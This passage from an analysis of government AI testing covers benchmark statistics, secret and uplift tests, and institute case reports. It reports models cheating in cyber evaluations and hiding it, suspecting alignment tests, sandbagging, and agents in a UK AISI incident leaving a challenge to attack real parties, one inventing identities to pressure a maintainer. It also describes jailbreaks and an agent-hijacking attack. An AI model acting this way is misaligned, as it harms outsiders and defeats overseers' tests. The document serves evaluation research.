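A developer that followed this advice would give a margin of error beside each score in its model reports and state whether the margin applied to the benchmark or to similar questions. It would also give the number of runs and say whether it had tuned its prompts on the same questions used for the reported scores. With those details and the scores for each question, a reader could repeat the calculations above.

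Reporting of this kind was not the norm in mid-2026. In July, five months after 800-3 came out, Chandrahas wrote that the dominant practice was to publish one accuracy figure per model and declare the model with the higher figure better. This is a judgement about the field as a whole, not an audit of the frontier developers' 2026 model reports, so some of them may already do better.

Error bars in a company's reports would be weak evidence that NIST had changed anything, because the company may have learned to use them from its own researchers or a textbook. Anthropic published a paper on adding error bars to evaluations in 2024, more than a year before either NIST document. *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, a 2025 talk, called that paper's approach "very myopic" and pointed out that better-suited statistical models had existed for 51 years. A citation of 800-2 or the use of NIST's distinction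 between benchmark and generalised accuracy would be stronger evidence, especially if the company's earlier reports had neither.

So far, the clearest uptake of 800-2 has been among other governments and researchers. The Network built its practice document on the draft, and Canada's institute cites both in a post. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (September 2026), a paper on statistics for AI graders, cites that post. The Network wrote its document for evaluators outside the companies, who can calculate margins of error for a developer's scores even if the developer doesn't, provided they have access to the model and enough money to rerun the test.

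## Experiments on whether the tests measure real risk

A benchmark score can have a small margin of error and still be a poor measure of risk. The model's training data may have included the questions, or the questions may have little to do with what an attacker would need. Government bodies have started to address the first problem with held-out tests, whose questions stay secret so that developers cannot train models on them.

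### Tests with secret questions

DualChem, the chemistry benchmark from Scale AI and the US centre, is a held-out test. According to FedScoop, the government chose the subject. Experts selected the 600 questions, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. The questions cover areas such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Earlier benchmarks focused on plainly harmful requests, whereas DualChem uses realistic questions about processes that could serve good or bad purposes, such as synthesising a protein.

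The frontier models that Scale tested typically got around 50% of the questions right, and the best got 67%. These figures are hard to interpret without a score for human chemists on the same questions. The UK's AISI reported that people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 48% on its own chemistry questions. A score of 67% could therefore be well above expert level, but the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty.

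The results on refusals are more worrying. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was differed a good deal from the experts', and when a model assessed a question as possibly dual-use, it usually answered anyway. Answering isn't always a mistake, since most people who ask such questions are presumably students and chemists. But Madhu Sehwag, the research lead at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, and found no such pattern.

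An official needs both results because the help a user gets depends on how often the model answers and how often its answers are correct. If a model can correctly answer 67% of a set of dangerous chemistry questions and responds to 90% of the set, the user gets correct answers to about 60% of them. If the model refused half the questions, that figure would fall to about a third, even though its chemistry ability would be unchanged.

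The secrecy protects the accuracy figure from being inflated by memorised answers. If a model has memorised a share m of the answers and would answer a share k of the other questions correctly, it scores m + (1 − m)k. A model with a true accuracy of 50% that had memorised 120 of the 600 answers would score 60%, the same as a model with a true accuracy of 60% in chemistry that had memorised none.

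NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which began in July 2026, applies the same idea to other subjects. In its road map, NIST (2026) invites data providers to submit an unpublished dataset and a matching task. Developers submit their models, and NIST tests them in a closed environment. NIST then publishes each model's name and scores, with measures of uncertainty. Data providers learn how well leading models perform on their data, and developers can compare their models with others on the same data. AITE started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests.

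AITE's first three tests are image analysis tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. They do not measure danger, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes AITE as focused on safety analysis. AITE is more relevant to safety as an example of how to run secret tests. NIST intends it to handle sensitive but unclassified data eventually, so a test that relied on classified knowledge of weapons would have to run elsewhere. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that users should not expect a model to do similarly well on new data and tasks, and this warning would apply to any small collection of tests.

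Because the test is secret, outsiders can't check it. If DualChem's answer key had 30 wrong answers, a flawless model would score 95%, and no independent chemist could find the errors. The Princeton researchers who commented on NIST's benchmark draft found mistakes in an answer key only because they could read it. Outsiders also can't judge whether a secret question has anything to do with making a weapon. Scale also has a commercial interest. Its policy head, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could easily build such tests for any other subject the government cares about.

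The US government has not made up for this by being open about the rest of its testing. It declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and the government had agreed to a settlement of sorts with it in September 2026.

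For weapons chemistry, the secrecy is probably worth it, because a public test would soon stop working and a public answer key could help an attacker. An institute could regain some scrutiny by letting a few vetted outside chemists read every question, and by publishing harmless questions after it has replaced them. It also has to keep the questions secret during testing. Anyone who tests a closed model over the internet sends the questions to the company that runs it, and the company could keep them. NIST's closed environment is meant to reduce that risk.

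### Tests with people

Sehwag said that Scale wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. Researchers need an experiment with people to measure that, because a set of questions for models doesn't test novices.

In the standard design, researchers randomly choose which volunteers get the model and which have only the internet. If volunteers chose for themselves, those who picked the model might also be more determined or better with computers, and the researchers would then mistake that difference for an effect of the model. Everyone attempts the same task, and the researchers compare an outcome chosen in advance, such as the share who finish, the time they take, or marks from experts who don't know which group produced the work.

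A benchmark score cannot replace a comparison of what attackers can do with and without the model. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* takes much the same marginal-risk approach as the misuse guideline. It recommends that evaluators identify the obstacle the model removes for a particular attacker, and the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or necessary expertise. A chemistry benchmark tests the model alone, without an attacker or a search engine for comparison. If a novice could have found most of the model's correct answers online, the score overstates the added danger. The novice might also ask the wrong questions or fail to notice a wrong answer. In a list of open questions about AI measurement, NIST notes that many evaluations lack relevant human baselines.

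*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. The tasks were relevant to biosecurity, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the others (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks where that comparison was possible.

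A ratio like this is hard to interpret without the baseline score. If novices with only the internet got 5% of the answers right, a ratio of 4.16 would mean that novices with a model got about 21% right. If the baseline were 20%, the same ratio would mean about 83%, which would be far more alarming.

Models working alone often did better than novices working with them, so the model's own benchmark score would have overstated the help these novices got. The gap could close without any new model if people learned to use the existing ones better.

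Scale AI's summary of the study, *LLM Novice Uplift*, reports that the advantage often grew as participants spent longer on a task, so a one-hour study might have missed much of it. The advantage was smaller on a long virology benchmark, probably because participants had received a key reference paper. Uplift therefore depends on what other resources the attacker has. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards, which is consistent with Scale's later findings in DualChem.

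The study took place entirely on computers to limit potential harm. Someone who can answer a hard virology question may still fail in a laboratory, where poor technique can ruin weeks of work. The results are therefore good evidence that models give novices knowledge they would otherwise lack, but weaker evidence that models enable novices to make a weapon.

Uplift studies also need many participants, which makes them expensive and slow. In the earlier invented example, two groups of 40 novices had success rates of 30% and 15%, and the result was inconclusive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, researchers would need about 120 people in each group. If the true rates were 10% and 5%, they would need about 430 in each group. By the time they had recruited that many people and marked their work, the developer might have replaced the model.

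The US centre has drafted SP 2400-801 to try to settle how to run such studies. It announced the draft in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and the draft is still open for comment.

### What benchmarks can still contribute

Because uplift studies are slow, institutes will keep using benchmarks to decide which models need an uplift study. They have to watch for questions that have become too easy. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, RAND, 2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty together with each model's ability. It found that many tasks were no longer informative and that recent gains came mostly on difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risks.

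Easy questions give little information about a model's ability. In the simplest version of the theory, the information from a question is p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. A question that the model gets right half the time gives 0.25, while one that it gets right 99% of the time gives about 0.01, or one twenty-fifth as much.

An average over all the questions can therefore hide the progress that matters. Suppose a model gets 500 of 600 biology questions right almost every time but scores only 20% on the other 100, which are the hardest. If its successor scores 60% on those 100, the total score rises by less than seven points, and an official who saw only the total might conclude that little had changed.

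### When several institutes test together

If two institutes give the same test to the same model and get different scores, the difference must come from chance or from how they ran the test. Joint exercises can help them find out which. In July 2025 AISI reported on one by the international Network, which aimed to improve methods for testing agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats.

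Tests of agents need this kind of work more than question-and-answer tests do, because the testers make many more decisions. For example, one institute might give an agent a web browser or count a half-finished fraud as a success, while another might not. If their results disagreed, the institutes could repeat the test, changing one of these choices at a time, to find out which had caused the disagreement. They could not learn this from the final scores alone.

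Joint tests can also make a politically sensitive result more credible. In July 2026 the British and American institutes published a preliminary joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. The US centre's mandate includes competition with China, so British participation makes the finding more credible. But this is only one joint assessment, and using the same software could lead both institutes to make the same mistakes.

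### More computing, higher scores

Testers also have to decide when to stop an agent, usually by limiting the number of steps, the amount of text it can process, the time or the cost. AISI explained in March 2026 that these limits used to make little difference, because many models soon lost track of a long task or failed to recover from mistakes. It found signs that the usual limits now lead testers to underestimate what recent models can do in cyber tasks.

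AISI later presented a wider study in *More compute, more capability*. For that study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested up to 12 models with different computing budgets on seven benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25%, with notable gains in cybersecurity and software. Tasks that take human experts longer also needed more computing, and newer models gained more from larger budgets than older ones did.

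The last finding means that a tester who uses only a small budget can miss progress between model generations. Suppose an old and a new model both complete 40% of a set of hacking tasks on a small budget. With ten times the budget, the old model reaches 42% and the new one 50%.

Estimates of how far open models are behind closed ones may shift in the same way. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that two recent open models did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. An official planning defences around such a figure should ask whether it would hold at a larger budget.

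No single budget is correct. A tester could test at several budgets, up to the most that the attacker in the threat profile could spend. A criminal group, for example, can spend more than a teenager. If the score is still rising at that limit, the tester should report this, because computing tends to get cheaper and the same attacker may be able to afford more of it next year.

### Cheating

A tight budget makes a model look less capable than it is. Cheating, which means acting outside the scope of the task, can have the opposite effect, because a model may appear to solve a hard problem when it has exploited the test or its environment. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability, and that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it.

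*Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, from The Decoder, reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and noted that "cheating" does not necessarily imply an intention to deceive.

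These rates don't measure how far off the scores were, because an attempt to cheat can fail, and testers can correct for the attempts they catch, although they may miss others. Testers also have to choose how to make the correction. Suppose a model succeeds in 60 of 100 runs, and the testers find that it cheated in 10 of those 60. If they count the 10 as failures, the score is 50%. If they exclude them, the score is 50 out of 90, or 56%. The model might have solved some of those 10 tasks properly, so its success rate without cheating could be anywhere from 50% to 60%.

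AISI found that models did not reliably report cheating when asked and often did not mention it in their written reasoning, so testers have to monitor what the models do. Testers should also keep records of the runs they exclude from the score. Getting around the rules of a hacking test may itself require some hacking skill, and a developer would want to know that its model does so without being told to.

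### Models that suspect a test

An alignment evaluation tests how a model behaves, for example whether it sabotages work or deceives its user. The result is useful only if the model would behave similarly outside the test. In its December 2026 post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

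This does not show that the model behaved better because it was suspicious. A tester could check by comparing the cases in which the model was suspicious with those in which it was not. But it was suspicious in 96% of cases, which leaves only four in every hundred for the comparison. If the model behaved well in all four, its true rate of misconduct when not suspicious could still be as high as 53%, at the 95% confidence level.

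A model's suspicion that it is being tested would matter less if it were equally suspicious in real use, because it would then have no reason to behave differently there. Developers could check how often it considers during ordinary work whether it is being tested. They could also make the tests more realistic, but that is difficult. In April 2026 AISI described putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

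Capability tests have a related problem called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. A model that recognised a weapons test and sandbagged would get a reassuringly low score, and running the test with more computing power might not correct the score. In December 2025, AISI published an evaluation of ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

### What to infer from a pass or a fail

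Suppose a model fails a safety test if testers find a dangerous ability and passes if they don't. In this example, which uses invented figures, an official thinks beforehand that there is a 20% chance that a new model has the ability. The test detects the ability 70% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when it is absent. If the model fails, the probability that it has the ability rises to 0.14/(0.14 + 0.08), or about 64%. If it passes, the probability falls to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.72), or about 8%.

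If a tight budget or sandbagging reduced the detection rate to 40%, the official would learn very little from a pass, which would lower the probability only from 20% to 14%.

A fail is usually more informative than a pass, because it comes with a record of what the model did. The developer should first read the transcripts. If they show that the model completed the dangerous task without cheating, the model has the ability, even if it passes later tests. The developer still doesn't know how much that ability would help a real attacker. An uplift study could measure this, and in the meantime the developer could restrict access or strengthen the safeguards. A high score on a set of questions justifies a weaker response, because it shows only that the model has relevant knowledge, but it is a good reason to run the slower tests.

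Failing a behavioural test shows that a model is capable of the misconduct in at least one situation, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use. Passing is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere if the model suspected nearly every time that it was being tested.

A pass can still support the narrow conclusion that these testers, with this budget and these tools, did not find the ability. That may be enough if the model did badly even with a budget larger than any likely attacker's, and the testers looked for signs of sandbagging. Officials who receive a pass without these details should ask for them, and an institute that tests under an agreement with the developer is better placed than most to get them. The developer should repeat the test after any large change to the model or its tools.

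## Case reports: what developers changed after government tests

Institutes test unreleased models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The first two American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each is a memorandum of understanding that gives the US institute access to major new models before and after their release. The institute also planned to do joint research with the companies on measuring and reducing risks, and to suggest safety improvements to them together with its British counterpart.

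On 5 May 2026 the US centre, by then called CAISI, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased leading models. The centre had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

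### What each side gives

NIST writes that developers frequently hand over models for testing with safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers find out whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon, which they couldn't do with a version that refuses to discuss the subject. The 2026 agreements also allow tests in classified environments, where evaluators can presumably use knowledge of weapons that they couldn't send to a company's servers.

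Time for testing is usually short. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by UK AISI in October 2024, describes three levels of testing. Automated tests took a few days, or up to two weeks with checking and reporting. Tests with some manual work took one to two weeks, and full red-teaming by experts, sometimes with an uplift study, could take several weeks. The institute moved up a level only when the quicker tests found something worrying or surprising. A company that allows ten days of access will therefore get mostly automated tests, and a problem that takes experts a month to find will probably not be found until after the release.

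The company gets the results, and in the United States specialists from other agencies may take part in the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The public sees much less. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed reports that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on what leading models can do. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the White House settled the details of its voluntary cyber tests in August, but that an official did not immediately explain how the government would report the results. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader, and had staff reporting to the White House. However, the centre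 published its draft on uplift studies later that month.

Neither of NIST's announcements mentions a duty for the company to fix a flaw, delay a release or explain why it ignored advice. The 2026 announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements". The company gets testers with national security expertise that it would struggle to hire.

The UK institute cannot compel access either. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites press reports that in September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. The institute's standard tests take less time than that, so a company could have released a model in the meantime without those tests.

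### The joint tests of 2024

The American and British institutes first shared results of parallel tests on an unreleased model in November 2024, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). They had tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October. A second report followed, covering o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December.

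The institutes tested both models on biology, hacking, and software and AI development. They also tested Sonnet's safeguards. Staff tried each set of tasks on a small practice sample, fixed problems with the prompts and the software, and then ran the full tests. The US institute had help testing o1 from specialists at the National Security Agency, CISA, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security.

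The table gives some of the scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. In both, the institutes compared the new model with several already on the market.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
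| US: improving machine learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Most of these differences gave nobody a reason to act. Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 hacking challenges, the best comparison model solved 14, and o1 solved 18, including three cryptography challenges that none of the others solved. In biology, the US institute found both new models about as good as existing ones, and better when they could use specialised software. The UK institute did not publish its biology results.

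The scores also depended a lot on the set-up. The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57% on the machine learning tasks in November. In December it was one of the comparison models for o1, and none of those averaged more than 49%, so its score must have fallen by at least eight points in a month. The institutes had adapted their agent software to cope with o1's trouble using tools, which may partly explain the drop. The published figures also conflict on one set of British hacking tasks, where NIST's summary gives o1 a success rate of 36% and the technical report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives 46%.

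The tests of Sonnet's safeguards had the most worrying result. The US institute tried publicly known jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse), and most of them worked. The UK institute added some jailbreaks of its own and could also routinely get past the safeguards. Both institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness.

The institutes do not say how many days they had access, only that it lasted for "a limited period". They shared their findings with each company before its model was released. They published the Sonnet results 28 days after that model's release and the o1 results 13 days after o1's.

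There is no public sign that either release changed. NIST's summaries mention no delay or repair, and Anthropic's release document mentions the joint test as part of the company's work with outside experts. Either company could have changed something without announcing it. The institutes had not set out to approve or block a release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers of the technical report on Sonnet not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or appropriate for release. The version of o1 that they tested lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public version.

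### Flaws that companies repaired

The evidence improved in September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described flaws that government testers had found and what the company did about them.

The US centre tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the centre used early access to learn how the product was built, and attacked it after its release in July. The testers found two new security flaws, but at first thought OpenAI's other defences made them useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and this attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and posed as the user on websites where the user had logged in. The centre told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI repaired the flaws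 within one business day.

It is hard to think of another explanation for that repair, since companies don't repair a flaw that they haven't heard of.

The UK institute's work with OpenAI went on for months. From May 2025 it tried to break the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. OpenAI gave the testers:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released
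- models with some of their guardrails removed
- its internal rules on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor users for safety

OpenAI switched off its system for banning accounts. Its team and the institute's team met about once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again.

The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by changing its policy enforcement or retraining its classifiers, the programs that detect harmful content. It also corrected settings that had let harmful material through unchecked. OpenAI said the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Testers could still find attacks that beat the whole system, but developing one took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings. With the banning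 system on, OpenAI would probably have caught ordinary attackers before they finished developing such an attack.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that look for attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Both institutes tested several versions before Anthropic deployed them on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers had models with full, partial and no protection. They could also see Anthropic's list of known weaknesses and the filters' scores, which showed how close each attempt had come.

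Anthropic patched one group of flaws and improved its detection of disguised requests. After the testers developed a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many different harmful requests, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of just blocking that method. This is probably the most valuable change in either company's account, because a patch may stop only one attack. However, it is hard for outsiders to judge because Anthropic does not describe the new structure. At the time of the post, the company was still working on its response to another universal jailbreak, which an automated system had found.

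Both companies attribute the findings to the access they gave testers. A tester who can see a filter's design doesn't have to guess where it is weak. But testers with this access also found some flaws that, as OpenAI points out, would have been very hard for a real attacker to find. A count of repaired flaws therefore overstates the number of attacks the repairs prevented.

### What the accounts leave out

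Nearly all the details come from the companies. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits the centre's work with "concrete security improvements" and refers readers to the companies' posts. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does much the same and adds that the work depended on access to non-public tools and details of the safeguards. The institutes are unlikely to have endorsed accounts they knew to be wrong, but they have not published their own list of what they reported.

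The companies also chose which cases to describe, and neither mentions a report that it rejected, so their posts don't show what share of reports they acted on. OpenAI writes only that "some" of the dozen or more British reports led to one kind of repair and "some" to another. NIST doesn't say how many of its 40-odd evaluations changed a product. An institute that relies on a company's goodwill for access to the company's next model also has little reason to publicise a rejection.

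Somebody else might have found the same flaws later. OpenAI had more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards, and Anthropic pays members of the public who report weaknesses. For some flaws, the government testers may only have led to an earlier fix, which would still be useful, particularly if people were already using the product. Others would have been more likely to miss the attack on ChatGPT Agent, because it took expertise in both ordinary computer security and AI.

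Systems were still vulnerable after these repairs. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) covers the UK AISI's review of its tests that December. Safeguards had improved, but AISI could still get past those of every system it tested, and protection varied by company. Two months later, AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Attackers now seem to need more effort to get past safeguards, but it is unknown how much of this is due to government testing, because the companies were also improving safeguards on their own.

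An institute could answer several of these questions without describing any flaw. Each year it could publish how many flaws it had reported to each company, how many the company had repaired and how quickly, and how many of the repairs survived a second attack. The nearest equivalent so far is a count of flaws found. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the annual report of the UK institute's parent department, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release.

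### Assessments without the developer's help

An institute does not need this cooperation to test a model such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. It can run the model on its own computers for as long as it likes and publish the results without asking the developer. It can also test a model through a public online service.

Assessments like these help people make decisions about a model. The British and American institutes found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in hacking ability, which officials could use to judge how urgently to strengthen their defences. A hospital considering a Chinese model could read a security assessment of it, then buy a different model or add its own filters.

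Tests run without the developer's involvement are much less likely to lead to a repair. The testers don't know how the safeguards were designed and don't meet weekly with the engineers who built them. They can send the developer a report, which the developer may well read, but there is no agreed way to follow it up. With an open model, even a willing developer can only fix the next version.

The US centre's recent public assessments have been of Chinese models, so outsiders know the most about the tests that are least likely to change a product. They have to rely on the companies for information about the other tests.

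### The UK institute's own incident

In July 2026, a government test put outsiders at risk. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had run a hacking challenge 122 times on simulated networks, using seven models. In ten runs, an agent left the challenge and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

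In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided, and only because people were alert.

The institute had given the agents open internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The agents did not break out of their sandbox. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. Nobody had told it not to deceive people. The behaviour started on 25 July, and the institute's general security monitoring flagged it on 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour.

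The institute already had guidelines on sandboxing and used finer controls on internet access in all its other tests. It allowed open access in hacking tests because it had decided, with earlier models, that the risk was acceptable. It says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It changed the practice only after an accident.

UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised three changes. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the institute had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests while they run, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments. It could then resume most of its work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet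 access is no longer standard in the institute's hacking tests. The old practice, the promise and the follow-up are all public, which makes this a fuller record of a change in practice than either company gave in 2025, although UK AISI, like the companies, is mostly reporting on itself.

The institute and Anthropic also investigated why the model had behaved as it did, and published their findings on the same day in October. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) treats this question as separate from security, because a test environment has to contain a model whether or not it behaves as expected. The institute's technical study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation.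 It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise a developer could dismiss almost any bad result by pointing out that the model thought it was in a test.

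AISI has since tested newer models for the same behaviour, and reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI may have finished most of the model's training before AISI disclosed the incident in August, so the result does not show that the company ignored the warning.

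## Studies that score developers against the guidance

Outsiders know about the 2025 repairs because two companies chose to describe them. Scoring studies cover more companies and use the same checklist for each. A researcher bases the checklist on a commitment or guideline, reads what each company has published, and awards a point for each item supported by enough evidence.

### The White House commitments

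In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the original wording. They then looked for evidence in documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports.

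One item is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team. The White House had not explained the word, so the researchers decided that a company must name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection passed because both had made the team's assessments part of preparing a launch and let it use a full range of tools against malicious users. Adobe failed because it described some of its AI ethics engineering team's work but gave no clear evidence of the team's power. Other researchers might have passed Adobe just for having the team, or failed every company because a company's own description of its team's authority is weak evidence.

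Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item and agreed on 363 (75.6%). Two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half. The whole group settled the 117 disagreements by discussion.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with four (13%).

The highest average, 92%, was for watermarks and other ways to mark AI-generated images and sound. Many companies got these points because they don't make models that generate images or sound. Anthropic, for example, got four of its 24 points this way. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment.

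Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 23% in their results. The figures differ only because Palantir gets zero in one place and full marks in the other; with just 16 companies, one firm can move the average by six points. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company with excellent security may prefer not to publish details that could help thieves, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two of the three points.

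Two items depended on the US institute. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to a forum that shares information, because they had joined the institute's consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, for their testing agreements with the institute. The second point is much more meaningful, because Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies gave the government anything non-public through the consortium.

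The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but the researchers suspect the early signatories' practices fitted the commitments better even before they signed.

### The Seoul commitments

According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 each promised to publish a safety framework listing the risks it considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds, and to publish the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

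METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that three of the 16 (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) already had a framework. By March 2025, seven of the other 13 had published one, though xAI's was still a draft. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of who has published what, shows that IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung had covered AI that runs on its devices. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute had published nothing. Of four companies that signed later, Magic and NVIDIA had frameworks and 01.AI and Minimax did not.

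That makes 12 out of 20. The count was also 12 in December 2025, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still found 12 in September 2026.

This is better evidence of government influence than the White House scores, because it has a baseline, a deadline and a specific document to look for. Among the original signatories, the number with a framework rose from three to ten in under a year. It seems unlikely that so many would have published one by the same date without the promise, though some of the seven probably would have done so eventually, as their competitors had.

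### What the frameworks contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 documents as they stood that December.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
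| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Only six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had both kinds of halting condition, although the Seoul signatories had promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not control.

The thresholds also leave a lot of room for interpretation. For chemical weapons, OpenAI's "High" threshold is a model that gives novices "meaningful" help to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's is a model that can "significantly" help people with a basic technical background. Neither threshold is numerical. But OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline does avoid a problem with the marginal-risk approach in NIST's misuse guideline, under which each dangerous model that a competitor releases makes the next one look safer.

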